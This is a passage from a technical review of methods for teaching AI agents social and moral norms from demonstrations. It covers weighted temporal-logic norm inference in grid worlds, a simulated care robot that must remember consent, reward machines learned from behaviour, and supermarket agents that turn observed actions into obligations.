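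The best behaviour depends on the ratio of w₂ to w₁. Below about 1.82, the demonstrator goes straight up through the bad cell. Between 1.82 and 9.5, it goes around through the centre cell. The centre is next to the bad cell, and a move there has a 1 in 15 chance of slipping into it, so between 9.5 and 14 the demonstrator takes a longer route along the right-hand side. Above 14, it doesn't try to reach the good cell.

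The last threshold follows from how a demonstrator that tries to stay in the good cell splits its time between the two cells. It stays by pushing against the wall, and each push has a 1 in 15 chance of sending it down into the bad cell. Getting out takes 15/14 steps on average, so it spends about one step in the bad cell for every 14 in the good one. Staying is no longer worthwhile once the bad cell counts more than 14 times as much as the good one.

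The researchers chose one pair of weights from each range and used their own planner to generate ten episodes of ten steps for each pair. They gave the learner the two true norms plus two "distraction" norms that the demonstrator did not have: to stay out of the good cell (w₃) and to always be in the bad cell (w₄). They set β to 150.

| Demonstrator's behaviour | True w₁, w₂ | Recovered w₁, w₂, w₃, w₄ | Cells with the right action |
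|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the bad cell | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.668, 0.332, 0, 0 | 9 of 9 |
| Around through the centre | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.324, 0.673, 0.002, 0 | 9 of 9 |
| Along the right-hand side | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.082, 0.898, 0, 0.019 | 9 of 9 |
| Gives up on the good cell | 0.06, 0.94 | 0, 0.934, 0.066, 0 | 5 of 9 |

In the first three runs, the distraction norms got almost no weight, and the recovered weights produced exactly the demonstrator's policy, even in cells for which the learner had no evidence. For example, the demonstrator that went straight up never entered the bottom right corner, but the learner still inferred what it would have done there, which a program that only copied observed actions could not have done.

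The learned weights are less accurate than the policies. The demonstrator that went straight up weighted both norms equally, but the learner gave reaching the good cell twice the weight of avoiding the bad one. Any w₁ above 0.355 produces the same policy, so the recordings could not correct this error. The estimate for the run along the right-hand side was much closer, at 0.082 for a true weight of 0.08. Only values between about 0.067 and 0.095 produce that route, so any weights that reproduced the policy would have been close.

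In the run where the demonstrator gave up on the good cell, the learner inferred that the demonstrator disliked that cell, when in fact it mildly wanted to be there. At every step the demonstrator is either in the good cell or out of it, so it always breaks either the norm to be there or the norm to stay away. Adding the same amount to both weights therefore adds the same penalty to every policy, so only the difference between the two weights, w₁ − w₃, affects behaviour. The true difference was 0.06, and the learner recovered −0.066.

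The learned policy differs from the demonstrator's in four cells. Two are corners where both actions push against a wall and have the same effect. The other two differences fit the mistaken inference. After slipping into the bad cell, the demonstrator moves up through the good cell, while the learner moves sideways. In the middle of the right-hand column, the demonstrator moves up and the learner moves down, away from the good cell.

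Kasenberg and Scheutz suspect that their choice of β caused the error, and a calculation with the true weights supports this. Each step in the good cell avoids a penalty of 0.06 but adds an expected penalty of 0.94/14 ≈ 0.067 from slips into the bad cell, so staying away is better by only about 0.007 per step. With β = 150, a noisily rational agent would favour staying away by odds of only three to one. But the demonstrator was a planner that always takes the better option, however small the advantage. A learner that expects noise will mistake such consistency for a strong preference, and here it could match the behaviour better by assuming a dislike of the good cell. The researchers report that a higher β gives better results but slows the search.

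Limited evidence may have contributed. The demonstrator shows its mild preference for the good cell most clearly after it slips into the bad one, and there is roughly a 40 per cent chance that this never happens in ten episodes.

### Weights in a new situation

Learned weights are meant to help an agent in conflicts it has not seen before. Kasenberg and Scheutz did not test this, since each learner acted in the same grid where it had watched the demonstrator. When the environment stays the same, choosing the wrong weights from within the possible range does no harm. Brown and Niekum prove the corresponding result for rewards. Any weights that make the demonstrator's whole policy optimal perform as well as the true ones, except for trivial weights that make every state equally good.

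The error can matter in a different environment. Suppose a larger grid has three bad cells in a row on the direct route, and going around them takes two extra steps. With the demonstrator's equal weights, the penalty is 2 × 0.5 = 1 for the detour and 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for the direct route, so the demonstrator goes around. With the recovered weights, the penalty is 1.34 for the detour and 1.00 for the direct route, so the learner walks through all three bad cells, even though it reproduced the demonstrator's policy perfectly in the small grid.

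According to Kasenberg and Scheutz, more varied demonstrations would make the weights more accurate, and a learner might obtain them by posing new dilemmas to people. Tracking the whole range of possible weights would also help. MORAL, a method from Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), does something close to this. It learns reward functions from several people's demonstrations of social norms and maintains a probability distribution over the weights that combine those functions. It uses this distribution to adjust an agent interactively to different preferences. The researchers tested it on a delivery task and an emergency task in which norms conflict. An agent with a distribution over weights can at least detect that its decision depends on an uncertain weight, whereas the grid-world learner has only a single set of weights and no measure of their uncertainty.

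The demonstrator was also unusually easy to learn from. It was the researchers' own planner, which optimised the same objective that the learner assumed, with the same discount, and chose evenly between equally good actions. The experiment shows that the learner can approximately reverse the planner. It provides no evidence about people, who may rank norms strictly, make exceptions, or judge a violation by something other than its duration. The program would return weights for such a person too, and nobody could tell from the weights alone that its assumptions were wrong.

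The grid did not test the main reason for using temporal logic either. The researchers chose LTL partly because it can express norms that depend on history, which a reward for the current state cannot. But the norms in this grid depend only on whether the demonstrator is currently in the good cell or the bad one. The violation cost is therefore a penalty for each step spent in the wrong place, which ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could have represented with two features.

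Kasenberg and Scheutz believe their approach would also work with other formal languages and other measures of violation. Researchers still weight logical rules, though not always in the same way. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025) uses a logic that measures the margin by which a requirement is met, such as how far a car stays below a speed limit. Each margin is multiplied by a weight, and when several requirements apply together, the smallest weighted margin determines the score. So doing well on one requirement cannot make up for doing badly on another, whereas in the grid world enough time in the good cell can make up for any number of steps in the bad one.

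### The list of norms

The learner can give weight only to norms on its list. Suppose a demonstrator considers the bad cell five times as important as the good one. That would normally take it through the centre, but it also has a norm against entering the centre cell, so it goes along the right-hand side. If the list leaves out the norm about the centre, the learner will infer from the route that the bad cell is more than nine times as important as the good one. It then has the wrong weight for a norm the demonstrator does have, and no sign that another norm is missing.

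The distraction norms tested the opposite problem, a list with too many norms. The test was easy because each distraction norm was the exact reverse of one the demonstrator had, so the behaviour mostly counted against it. A norm that the demonstrator didn't hold but happened to satisfy would be harder to reject. For example, the demonstrator that went straight up entered the centre cell only when it slipped, so its behaviour would mostly fit the norm "Stay out of the centre cell".

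The method learns only the relative importance of predefined norms, so *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* overstates what it does in describing it as learning norms from observation without predefined ones. The researchers who developed the method had already inferred norms from behaviour in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017), but only one at a time. Kasenberg planned to combine the two methods so that an agent could learn several norms and their weights.

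A designer who does not know which norms matter would want to include many, but the method cannot handle a long list. The learner's running time, like the planner's, grows exponentially with the number of norms. The learner also has to update the costs after every change to the weights, and the experiment allowed it up to 10,000 rounds. Kasenberg and Scheutz conclude that this makes the method impractical on real systems.

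In 2025, Scheutz and Little still wrote, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, that the earlier methods had formal guarantees but were "only feasible in small domains". The guarantees should not be assumed to cover the recovered weights, since the 2018 paper does not prove that the search finds the best ones. Scheutz and Little also object that these methods do not represent obligations and prohibitions explicitly. Each norm is a formula that the agent tries to make true, but nothing in the formula marks it as an obligation, so the agent cannot reason about what is obligatory and what is merely permitted.

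*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* raises two further objections to this kind of system. First, most such systems do not separate a norm from the context in which it applies. In the grid world, each norm has one weight for all occasions, but the weight of a promise depends on what was promised, as in the café case. Second, the behavioural data usually come from people, and people hold artificial agents to different moral standards than they hold each other. A robot that recovered a person's weights exactly could still behave in ways that people would not accept from a robot.

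*Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents a system that treats the context separately from the rest of the state and learns from an expert how much each norm counts in each context. The paper also shows that the computation it needs remains manageable as the number of norms grows. But the system assumes that the expert has a priority for every possible norm in the environment, and it represents each norm by a reward function instead of a logical formula. If that reward depends only on the present state, it cannot express a norm about what happened earlier, such as whether someone gave permission.

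## A care robot that must remember consent

Whether a carer may do something can depend on what the patient said an hour ago. *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) used such a case to compare IRL, which assumes that a demonstrator is maximising a reward, with norm inference, which assumes that the demonstrator is trying to follow a norm. Either assumption may be wrong, and one mistake may be more serious than the other.

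In the simulation, a robot looks after a sick person and must give care if and only if the person wants it. The person signals this only occasionally, so the robot has to remember the last signal. At each step the person consents with probability 0.1, withdraws consent with probability 0.1, and otherwise gives no signal. The person's wish never changes without a signal. The robot has two actions, "care" and "nocare". A state records whether the robot gave care at the previous step (careGiven) and whether the person is consenting (consentGiven) or withdrawing consent (consentWithdrawn) at the current step. This gives six states, none of which has an entry for what the person currently wants.

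The norm in LTL is

G((consentGiven → ((X careGiven) U consentWithdrawn)) ∧ (consentWithdrawn → ((¬X careGiven) U consentGiven)))

The formula means that once the person consents, the robot gives care at every step until the person withdraws consent, and then gives none until the person consents again. It needs the operator X ("next") because an action shows up in the state one step later. Read strictly, the formula also contains a small mistake, because "until" in LTL requires the second event to happen eventually. If a patient consented and never withdrew consent, the robot could not keep the norm. This causes no problem in the simulation, where every signal eventually comes.

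### Why the reward learner failed

Kasenberg and colleagues used their own planner as the demonstrator, and it followed this norm for 30 trajectories of 30 steps each. A standard IRL program then inferred a reward for each of the six states, computed the best policy for those rewards, and acted on it for another 30 trajectories. They repeated this 500 times. In every trial, the IRL agent either gave care without consent or withheld care that the person wanted in 30 to 70 per cent of steps, compared with the 50 per cent expected from choosing at random.

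Kasenberg and colleagues attribute the failure to the robot's lack of memory. If the reward depends only on the current state, so does the best policy, whereas the right action depends on the last signal, which may have come many steps ago. But in this task the current state records whether the robot gave care at the previous step, and a robot that has obeyed so far did so exactly when the person wanted it. Using only the current state, it can therefore obey any new signal, repeat its last action when there is none, and never break the norm.

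The narrower reason the agent failed is that its rewards depended only on states. In this world, the robot's action determines careGiven and chance determines the signal, so the next state does not depend on the current one. If giving care leads to better-rewarded states on average, it does so whatever the person has just said. The best policy is therefore always to give care or never to give it, unless the two are equally good, in which case all policies are. A robot that always gives care is wrong whenever the person doesn't want it, which is about half the time. Random variation in the signals accounts for most of the spread around that figure.

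A reward for combinations of state and action would have worked. For example, the robot could earn one point for obeying a new signal and one point for repeating its last action when there was none. But after a mistake, this robot would keep doing the wrong thing until the next signal, which takes five steps on average, while a robot that remembered the person's wish would correct itself at once. The reward would also fail if the robot had anything else to do. If it had to stop to recharge, careGiven would be false afterwards whether or not the person wanted care, and the robot could not learn whether to resume from any reward based only on the current state and action. The claim that some norms need memory is therefore correct, although this experiment does not establish it.

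### Searching for a formula

Norm inference builds candidate formulas from a list of propositions, such as consentGiven. Finding a formula that the demonstrator never breaks is easy. According to *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025), a survey of ways to learn LTL formulas, the smallest formula consistent with good examples alone is "true", which every trajectory satisfies. Most methods therefore learn from bad examples as well, but someone who watches people keep a norm may never see it broken.

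The method in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* uses random behaviour in place of bad examples. It gives each candidate formula φ the score

Obj(φ) = Viol(φ, demonstrator) − Viol(φ, random behaviour)

where Viol is the violation cost, and lower scores are better. "True" scores zero, because an agent acting at random satisfies it as well as the demonstrator does. A formula scores well if the demonstrator keeps it and random behaviour would often break it. The program also counts the symbols in each formula, and it returns every formula for which it has found no alternative that is better on one count and at least as good on the other. It searches by genetic programming, which imitates evolution. It begins with 100 formulas, swaps parts between them, makes random changes and keeps the better ones, for 50 generations.

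Kasenberg and Scheutz tried this in two small worlds, with 20 runs in each. In the simpler one, an agent wants to be in a good state at all times, but each attempt to get there has only a 1% chance of success. The demonstrator tried at all 30 recorded steps and succeeded once. When the program scored formulas by the states that occurred, in 18 of the 20 runs it returned a norm that nothing could satisfy. When it scored them by the actions the demonstrator chose, it returned the true norm every time. This result is useful for learning norms from people, who often try to keep a norm and fail.

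The other world was a room with a vacuum cleaner whose norm was to vacuum at every step until the room was clean. The program never returned this norm. In every run it returned "the room is always clean" and "the room always gets clean sooner or later", which are shorter and fit the recordings about as well. The search did find the true formula but discarded it for the second of these, which scored slightly better, so more computing time would not have helped. In this room the inferred norms lead to the same behaviour as the true one. In a house with a human cleaner, a robot with an inferred norm could leave the work to the human, while the true norm would still require it to vacuum.

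The search was also slow. In the vacuum cleaner's room, which has only 77 states, scoring by actions took about nine hours on average. The consent norm has 15 symbols, compared with five for the cleaning norm, and the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with length. Kasenberg and colleagues did not run norm inference on the consent task, saying only that it could find the norm in principle but would take a long time. The two tests from 2017 don't show norm inference succeeding where IRL fails either, since Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that a reward function could represent the norm in both and that IRL would probably find it faster.

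Researchers have since made the search much faster, though with more help from people. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, keep a list of all formulas up to a certain size that fit the evidence so far. The program finds a sequence of events that satisfies one formula but not another, and asks a teacher whether it is acceptable. In their example, a delivery robot must follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. When the teacher rejects the sequence "pickup, pickup, deliver", the program can drop the weaker rule that every pickup needs a delivery eventually. The program identified all 36 target formulas, from as many as 5.1 million candidates, with fewer than seven questions on average after ten initial examples. The teacher in these experiments was a program that never misjudged a sequence. A patient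 could also answer such questions, but the robot would then no longer be learning only by watching.

Real recordings also contain errors. If a microphone misses a patient's "no, thank you", a considerate carer seems to stop for no reason. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) therefore considers every version of a recording that differs from it in at most a set number of details, since any of them might be correct. The formula has to fit at least one version of each recording, with a limited share of exceptions allowed. In the paper's tests, this approach produced formulas closer to the true ones than a method that assumed the recordings were accurate.

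### A demonstrator without norms

To find out what happens when a learner looks for norms that do not exist, Kasenberg and colleagues built a demonstrator that only maximised rewards. It moved on a four-by-four grid, where each cell had a reward drawn from a normal distribution. One move in five went in a wrong direction. The demonstrator produced 30 trajectories of 30 steps each. Norm inference, with one proposition for each cell, then searched for norms that explained these trajectories, and an apprentice acted on each norm the inference returned. Over 50 trials, the apprentice often earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator.

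The test was probably easier than it sounds. An agent does well on a grid like this by going to a high-reward cell and staying in or near it. "Always be in that cell" is a two-symbol norm, and an apprentice that follows it will collect most of the reward. Kasenberg and colleagues also don't report IRL's performance on the same recordings, so the test does not measure how much a learner loses by wrongly assuming norms.

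They combine the results into what they call a "normative wager":

| | Demonstrator maximises rewards | Demonstrator follows norms |
|---|---|---|
| Learner uses IRL | Works | Cannot represent norms that depend on history |
| Learner uses norm inference | Can still find patterns in the behaviour | Works |

According to this table, a learner that does not know what kind of demonstrator it is watching should assume that the demonstrator has norms, because that is the safer mistake. The paper's defence of this assumption draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that people can often predict an object's behaviour by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires, a strategy he called the intentional stance. This can work even if the object has no beliefs. Similarly, a learner can attribute a norm to a demonstrator that has none and still predict what it will do.

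A robot may also use a learned norm to decide what to do and to explain its actions. Suppose a carer opens the curtains before breakfast every day because she likes the light. A robot that infers the norm "the curtains must be open before breakfast" predicts her behaviour perfectly, but it would also open them for a patient with a migraine and tell anyone who asked that it had to. In a care home this is a smaller mistake than ignoring a refusal, which supports the wager. But where people act mostly from habit and taste, a learner that assumes norms would infer many false ones.

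The table also overstates the evidence. The entry for norm inference with a norm-following demonstrator is based on the two small worlds from 2017, and in one of them the program did not recover the norm. The entry against IRL concerns memory, which is separate from whether people follow norms or maximise rewards. A norm such as "do not injure" needs no memory, and a reward can depend on the past if the learner can represent it.

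People may also do both at once, as when a barista takes the quickest route to the customer but never tilts a full cup. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, assume a demonstrator who obeys an LTL formula and, within its limits, tries to minimise some quantity, such as effort. This lets them learn from good examples alone, which matters because asking someone to demonstrate spills and collisions would be unsafe. If a candidate formula permits a way of doing the task that uses much less of that quantity than the demonstrator did, the formula is probably missing a constraint. They prove that under mild assumptions the method returns the shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations, and they tested it on models of a robot arm and a quadrotor. However, the learner has to know roughly what the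 demonstrator is trying to minimise. If it assumed that a carer wanted the shortest route when she was walking round a bed to stretch her legs, it could wrongly infer a rule against the direct route.

### Adding consent to the state

If the designers of the consent experiment had recorded the last signal in the state, a reward for states in which the robot's care matches the person's wish would have produced the right behaviour. Kasenberg and colleagues accept this but argue that an agent that is still learning norms doesn't know what it will need to remember. They consider three ways to supply the missing information.

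If the designers choose what to record, they have to foresee which past events will matter, and the paper describes this as "virtually equivalent to knowing the norm". If the robot records everything, it never encounters the same state twice and cannot generalise. The remaining option is for the robot to work out what to remember as it learns. Norm inference does this, because the automaton for a formula stores exactly the part of the past that the formula refers to.

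The argument against relying on the designers is too strong. A care robot's designers can foresee that consent will matter even if they don't know which actions require it, how long it lasts or who may give it for a confused patient. They can make the robot record consent and leave it to learn those details. The argument works better for norms nobody anticipated, such as a family's rule that whoever cooked does not wash up.

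Kasenberg and colleagues also grant that methods other than norm inference could learn what to remember. One such method could learn a memory and a reward function together, perhaps with a recurrent neural network, whose internal state carries information from one step to the next. They doubt that such a network would suit ethical uses, because people cannot easily read what it has stored.

### Rewards with a memory

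A reward machine provides that kind of memory in a more readable form. It is a small automaton whose nodes stand for what has happened so far. At each step it reads which propositions are true, gives a reward that depends on its current node, and moves to another node or stays where it is. Two nodes are enough for the consent task:

| Node | Reward for care | Reward for no care | Signal that leads to the other node |
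|---|---|---|---|
| Care wanted | 1 | 0 | consentWithdrawn |
| Care not wanted | 0 | 1 | consentGiven |

A robot that starts in "Care not wanted" and maximises this reward follows the norm, and if it slips, it corrects itself at the next step. The machine is very similar to the automaton with penalties that Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner builds from an LTL formula. So reward functions can express norms about the past if they include a memory.

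Researchers first wrote reward machines by hand to give tasks to reinforcement learning agents. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* showed that an agent can learn one from its own experience. Unlike such an agent, however, someone who watches a demonstrator cannot see the rewards.

Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, learned reward machines from behaviour alone. Their program starts with a random machine and calculates how probable the recorded behaviour would be if a noisily rational demonstrator were rewarded by that machine. It then makes random changes to the machine, keeping every change that improves the fit and, to avoid getting stuck, some that worsen it. They tested the program in three grid worlds. In the first, the demonstrator must reach a charging station while avoiding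 lava and water, and if it gets wet it must dry itself on a towel first. In the other two, the demonstrator brings coffee to an office, and in the harder version strong coffee is worth 2 and weak coffee 1. The learner earned as much as the demonstrator in the first world and more in the other two. In the harder coffee world it averaged 2.0 per episode, compared with the demonstrator's 1.37, because it maximised the inferred reward without copying the demonstrator's errors.

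Topper and colleagues helped the program considerably by giving it the number of nodes in the machine and the possible reward values. For the harder coffee task, it also had 300 recordings of 100 steps each. But the task also shows an advantage of rewards, which can rank strong coffee above weak coffee and weak coffee above none. A single LTL formula cannot express this ranking because it is either true or false of a trajectory, so a norm-based learner would need several norms with weights.

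*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) gives a more exact method. If a demonstrator acts differently in the same state after two different histories, those histories must have led to different nodes. The program collects such pairs and looks for the smallest machine in which the two histories in each pair lead to different nodes. Ordinary IRL then finds the rewards. The paper proves that the result leads to the same behaviour as the true machine, provided that the program is given the demonstrator's choice probabilities after every history up to a certain length. That length is the number of states times the square of the largest number of nodes the machine might have, which for the consent task is 6 × 2² = 24 steps. Much shorter histories can be enough. For a robot that patrols four rooms in order, the formula gives 256 steps, but histories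 of six steps were enough.

In the consent task, a demonstrator shows that it remembers a refusal if it has just given care and then stops while the person is silent and their last signal was a refusal. This situation arises only after a slip, when the demonstrator has given care despite the refusal. After the first signal, a demonstrator that never slips behaves exactly like one that obeys new signals and otherwise repeats its last action, so no learner could tell them apart from recordings. Kasenberg and colleagues' demonstrator was a planner that did not make mistakes. Shehab and colleagues assume a noisily rational demonstrator, whose mistakes create the situations that show whether it remembers.

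The method also has trouble when a violation leaves no trace in later behaviour. In one test, a robot had to stack blocks in a certain order without making a forbidden arrangement on the way. After finishing, it moved at random, whether or not it had broken the rule. More than a thousand machines with up to four nodes fitted its behaviour. Violations of human norms are easier to detect when people apologise or make amends.

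Shehab and colleagues also applied the method to 200 recorded trajectories of thirsty mice in a maze. Allowing at most two nodes, they obtained a reward machine that fits other researchers' reports that the mice look for water first and, after drinking, explore or go home. Nobody knows the true reward machine of a mouse, so this is a much weaker check than the ones on simulated robots.

All these methods need a list of propositions. Kasenberg and colleagues had already conceded this about norm inference, while noting that IRL usually needs a list of features too. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) remove this requirement in small worlds. On a grid of 16 cells, a robot carried goods from a pickup point to a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. Without any labels, the program inferred that the pickup cell, the drop-off cell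 and the four dangerous cells each had a role of their own and that all the other cells were alike, but it could not name these roles. In a care home, such a program might detect that a certain sound changes what the carer does next, but a person would have to specify that the sound means "no".

The computation was heavy even on 16 cells. For the robot patrolling four rooms, the program had to handle 414 million pairs of histories, which took about 25 gigabytes of memory. A version that checked how the demonstrator would act after selected longer histories needed only 292,000 pairs. Shehab and colleagues describe the work as a foundation and not yet a practical tool, since it assumes a finite set of states and direct access to the demonstrator's policy. The method in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) goes further by learning both the automaton and the propositions from raw observations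 such as images, but its agent learns a task by reinforcement rather than by watching somebody else.

Shehab and colleagues also distinguish two reasons why an agent may need a memory. It may be unable to observe something about the present, or its task may depend on what it has already done. The consent robot needs memory mainly for the first reason, because it cannot see the person's current wish between signals. It could often ask instead, which would also be safer because real patients change their minds without saying so, a possibility the simulation excludes. However, if the robot has promised to come back at six, it has to remember what it said, because looking at the patient will not reveal the promise.

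Reward learning can therefore now represent the norm it could not represent in 2018, and in small simulated worlds it can recover rules of this kind from behaviour. A two-node machine is also about as easy to read as the LTL formula. But a reward machine represents both a preference for strong coffee and a duty to respect a refusal as numbers attached to nodes. Norm inference has the opposite problem, since it would turn the preference for strong coffee into a rule.

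## Shoppers in a supermarket: from what people do to what they must do

A shopper who walks straight from the entrance to the baskets may be obeying a rule, saving steps or following a habit. Scheutz and Little built a learner that makes no distinction between these. It watches demonstrators do a task and converts their actions directly into obligations and permissions, which is much faster than searching for LTL formulas. For each state, it reasons as follows:

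- If demonstrators have only ever taken one action there, that action is obligatory.
- If they have taken different actions, each of those actions is permitted and none is obligatory.
- Any action that nobody has taken there is forbidden, unless the learner has instructions or evidence to the contrary.

The conclusion about differing actions follows from the assumption that all demonstrators obey the same norms. If one action were obligatory, nobody would have taken another. The other two conclusions are guesses, because people may all take the same action because they prefer it, or never take an action because they don't need it.

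### Three shoppers

Suppose a small shop has an entrance, a bread aisle, a dairy aisle and a basket stand. Ann walks north from the entrance to the bread aisle, then east to the stand, and takes a basket. Ben walks east to the dairy aisle, then north to the stand, and takes a basket. Cem follows Ann's route but waits for one step in the bread aisle to let someone pass.

| Place | After Ann | After Ben | After Cem |
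|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance | Must go north | May go north or east | May go north or east |
| Bread aisle | Must go east | Must go east | May go east or wait |
| Dairy aisle | Everything forbidden | Must go north | Must go north |
| Basket stand | Must take a basket | Must take a basket | Must take a basket |

One shopper is enough to create a duty in every place she visits. Later shoppers can turn that duty into a permission, but not the reverse, so duties survive most easily where there is little evidence. For example, the duty to go north from the dairy aisle depends on Ben alone. Scheutz and Little call their learner "maximally conservative", and it is cautious about what the robot may do, but it infers duties from very little evidence.

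The robot then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to choose among the permitted actions. In this shop it only has to learn which way to go from the entrance and whether to wait in the bread aisle. It can also do better than any of its demonstrators. If one shopper takes a short route to the baskets and a long one to the checkout, and another does the reverse, the robot can combine the two short routes.

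Scheutz and Little argue that no permitted action can violate a norm if every action has its intended effect. Their argument fails for norms that depend on duration. One norm in their simulation forbids standing too close to the exit for too long. If a shopper pauses there for one step, waiting becomes permitted at that spot, and a robot that keeps waiting there will block the exit even though each step is permitted. A robot that loses a point for every step has little reason to do this.

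### What the trained shoppers showed

The researchers tested the method in a simulated supermarket. In the first task, the agent had to fetch a basket, and its state was its position on a grid of 19 by 23 squares (437 in total). Of these, 88 were inaccessible or next to the baskets, where the task ended. From 1,000 demonstrations, the learner derived an obligatory action for 278 of the other 349 squares, about 80 per cent.

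An agent restricted to the obligatory and permitted actions completed the task nearly every time from the start of training, while an ordinary reinforcement learner needed about 1,500 episodes to do well. The restricted agent also committed no violations, whereas an ordinary learner on a full shopping trip could commit more than 50 per episode early in training. An IRL program took about 50 hours on the basket task alone, which Scheutz and Little consider too slow for anything more complex.

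The comparison leaves out the training needed to produce the demonstrations. The demonstrator was a program trained by ordinary reinforcement learning over 2,500 episodes. It gained 1,000 points for reaching the baskets, lost one point for every other step and lost 50 for each norm violation. In most squares the new agent only had to repeat what this program did, so its early success is unsurprising. A program that just copied the demonstrator might have done as well, but Scheutz and Little leave that comparison for future work.

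The IRL program recovered roughly the right reward, 1,000 for reaching the baskets and −1 for each step. This reward explains fairly accurately why the demonstrator walked as it did, which the 278 obligations do not, though Scheutz and Little object that it is of no use for learning normative principles. The simulation has twelve norms, including norms against shoplifting, colliding with people and putting food back on the wrong shelf. All twelve are prohibitions, and none requires a shopper to walk north from a particular square. The 80 per cent figure measures how consistently the demonstrator moved, which is little evidence of what shoppers must do.

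The method also requires that no accidents happen. If a supermarket robot slipped into a square that no demonstrator had visited, every action there would be forbidden. Scheutz and Little suggest that the robot might try actions until it reached a familiar square, or rely on more general duties.

### Duties from shared points

A second algorithm looks for such duties by comparing recordings of complete shopping trips. It lists, in order, the places that all the trips pass through, and checks what changes between each place and the next. It treats each change as a possible duty.

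The researchers applied it to two trips, one to buy chicken and one to buy lettuce. The routes differed, but both passed through the square next to the baskets. Before it neither shopper had a basket, and afterwards both did. The learner concluded:

F O has(agent, basket)

In words, the shopper must have a basket at some point in the trip. By the next shared place, both baskets contained food, so the learner inferred a duty to put something in the basket. From later changes, it inferred duties to pay and to leave. Because the learner can keep these duties in order, a robot could explain that it had to pay before leaving. A duty to get a basket also applies in other supermarkets, unlike a duty to walk north from a certain square.

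Only the duty to pay corresponds to one of the twelve norms, the one against leaving with unpaid food. A customer who finds the milk sold out and goes home with nothing violates no norm, but fails three of the four duties. The duties match the plan the researchers gave the demonstrator, which was to get a basket, collect the items, pay and leave, finishing each step before starting the next. The learner recovered this plan, and nothing in the recordings showed that only one step was required by a norm.

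### What is usual and what is required

Philosophers since David Hume have distinguished what people do from what they ought to do. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that the actions their agent classifies as obligatory "might simply be 'the best actions'", and that those it classifies as forbidden might only be inefficient.

The error is more serious when the demonstrators behave badly. If every recorded shopper walks past the checkout with unpaid food, the learner infers that walking past is obligatory and that paying, which nobody did, is forbidden. Scheutz and Little exclude this case by assuming that all demonstrators obey the norms, which their simulation could check automatically. In a real shop, somebody who already knew the norms would have to choose the demonstrators. That is feasible if a robot learns from trained staff, but not if it learns from whoever comes in.

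The learner also loses the information that norm conflicts provide. If a shopper knocks into a shelf to avoid hitting a child, the learner records that moving towards the shelf was obligatory. It doesn't record that the shopper broke one norm to keep another, so it doesn't learn which norm mattered more. Scheutz and Little criticise IRL for representing only choices of action and not conflicts, but their own learner's rules for single states have the same limitation.

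Some methods are more cautious about inferring prohibitions from what people don't do. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes research that uses past compliance to estimate how likely it is that an action is prohibited, without any record of enforcement. A probability is easier to revise than a flat prohibition, but it still cannot show whether people avoid an action because of a norm or because they have no use for it.

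Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, propose two tests for whether a shared pattern of behavior is a norm. If every animal in a dry landscape drinks at the same water hole, the landscape explains the pattern and no norm is needed. The first test is therefore whether the pattern disappears when members of the group can no longer reward or punish one another. Shoppers would still take the shortest route to the baskets if nobody could react to them, but many might stop paying. The second test is whether similar communities could have settled on different patterns, as countries have with the side of the road they drive on. This suits conventions, but it would exclude a moral norm that every community arrives at. Both tests require an experimenter who can change the community or run it again, which a robot that only watches cannot do.

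Without such experiments, a learner needs other evidence. *A note on norms and evidence* lists three kinds that can show that a regularity has normative force: statements of what people believe, criticism of those who break the norm, and explicit statements of the norm itself. Asking people what is normal is less helpful, because Bear and Knobe found in four studies that people's idea of the normal combines what is average with what is ideal.

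### Two separate entries for each act

Olson and Forbus (2021), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, record how common an act is separately from whether it is permissible. They reject definitions of a norm that require people both to follow it and to demand it, because people often do what they condemn, such as cheating, which is common even though few would call it permissible.

Their system learns from English sentences. It treats "You should not steal" as evidence about permissibility and "People sometimes steal" as evidence about frequency. For each sentence, it assigns 0.9 of the available belief to the claim and leaves 0.1 unassigned, because no speaker is completely reliable. It then combines the evidence into an interval, whose lower end is the support for the claim and whose upper end is the share of belief that does not contradict it. After one sentence, the interval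 is 0.9 to 1. The system accepts the claim because the midpoint, 0.95, is above the threshold of 0.9.

In one example, a bus driver and a sign allow eating on the bus, two friends forbid it, and a stranger recommends it. The intervals for "optional" and "impermissible" are both 0.47 to 0.48, so the system accepts neither. It can still assign high confidence to the claim that people rarely eat on buses, because it records that claim separately.

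The method can also represent the uncertainty that remains after a single observation. Olson and Forbus describe a child who sees another child throw peanut shells on a restaurant floor while no one objects. The silence suggests that throwing the shells is not forbidden, but it could be optional or obligatory. The system could assign belief to these two possibilities together, without dividing it between them. From the same scene, the supermarket learner would classify throwing the shells as obligatory.

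In a test with 100 sentences that stated norms and 135 that did not, the system recognised all 100 and mistook four of the others for norms. It then correctly answered all 47 questions about permissibility and all 47 about frequency. The questions concerned the sentences it had just read, so the test shows that it can keep the two kinds of information apart once people have stated them, but not that a program can separate them by watching people.

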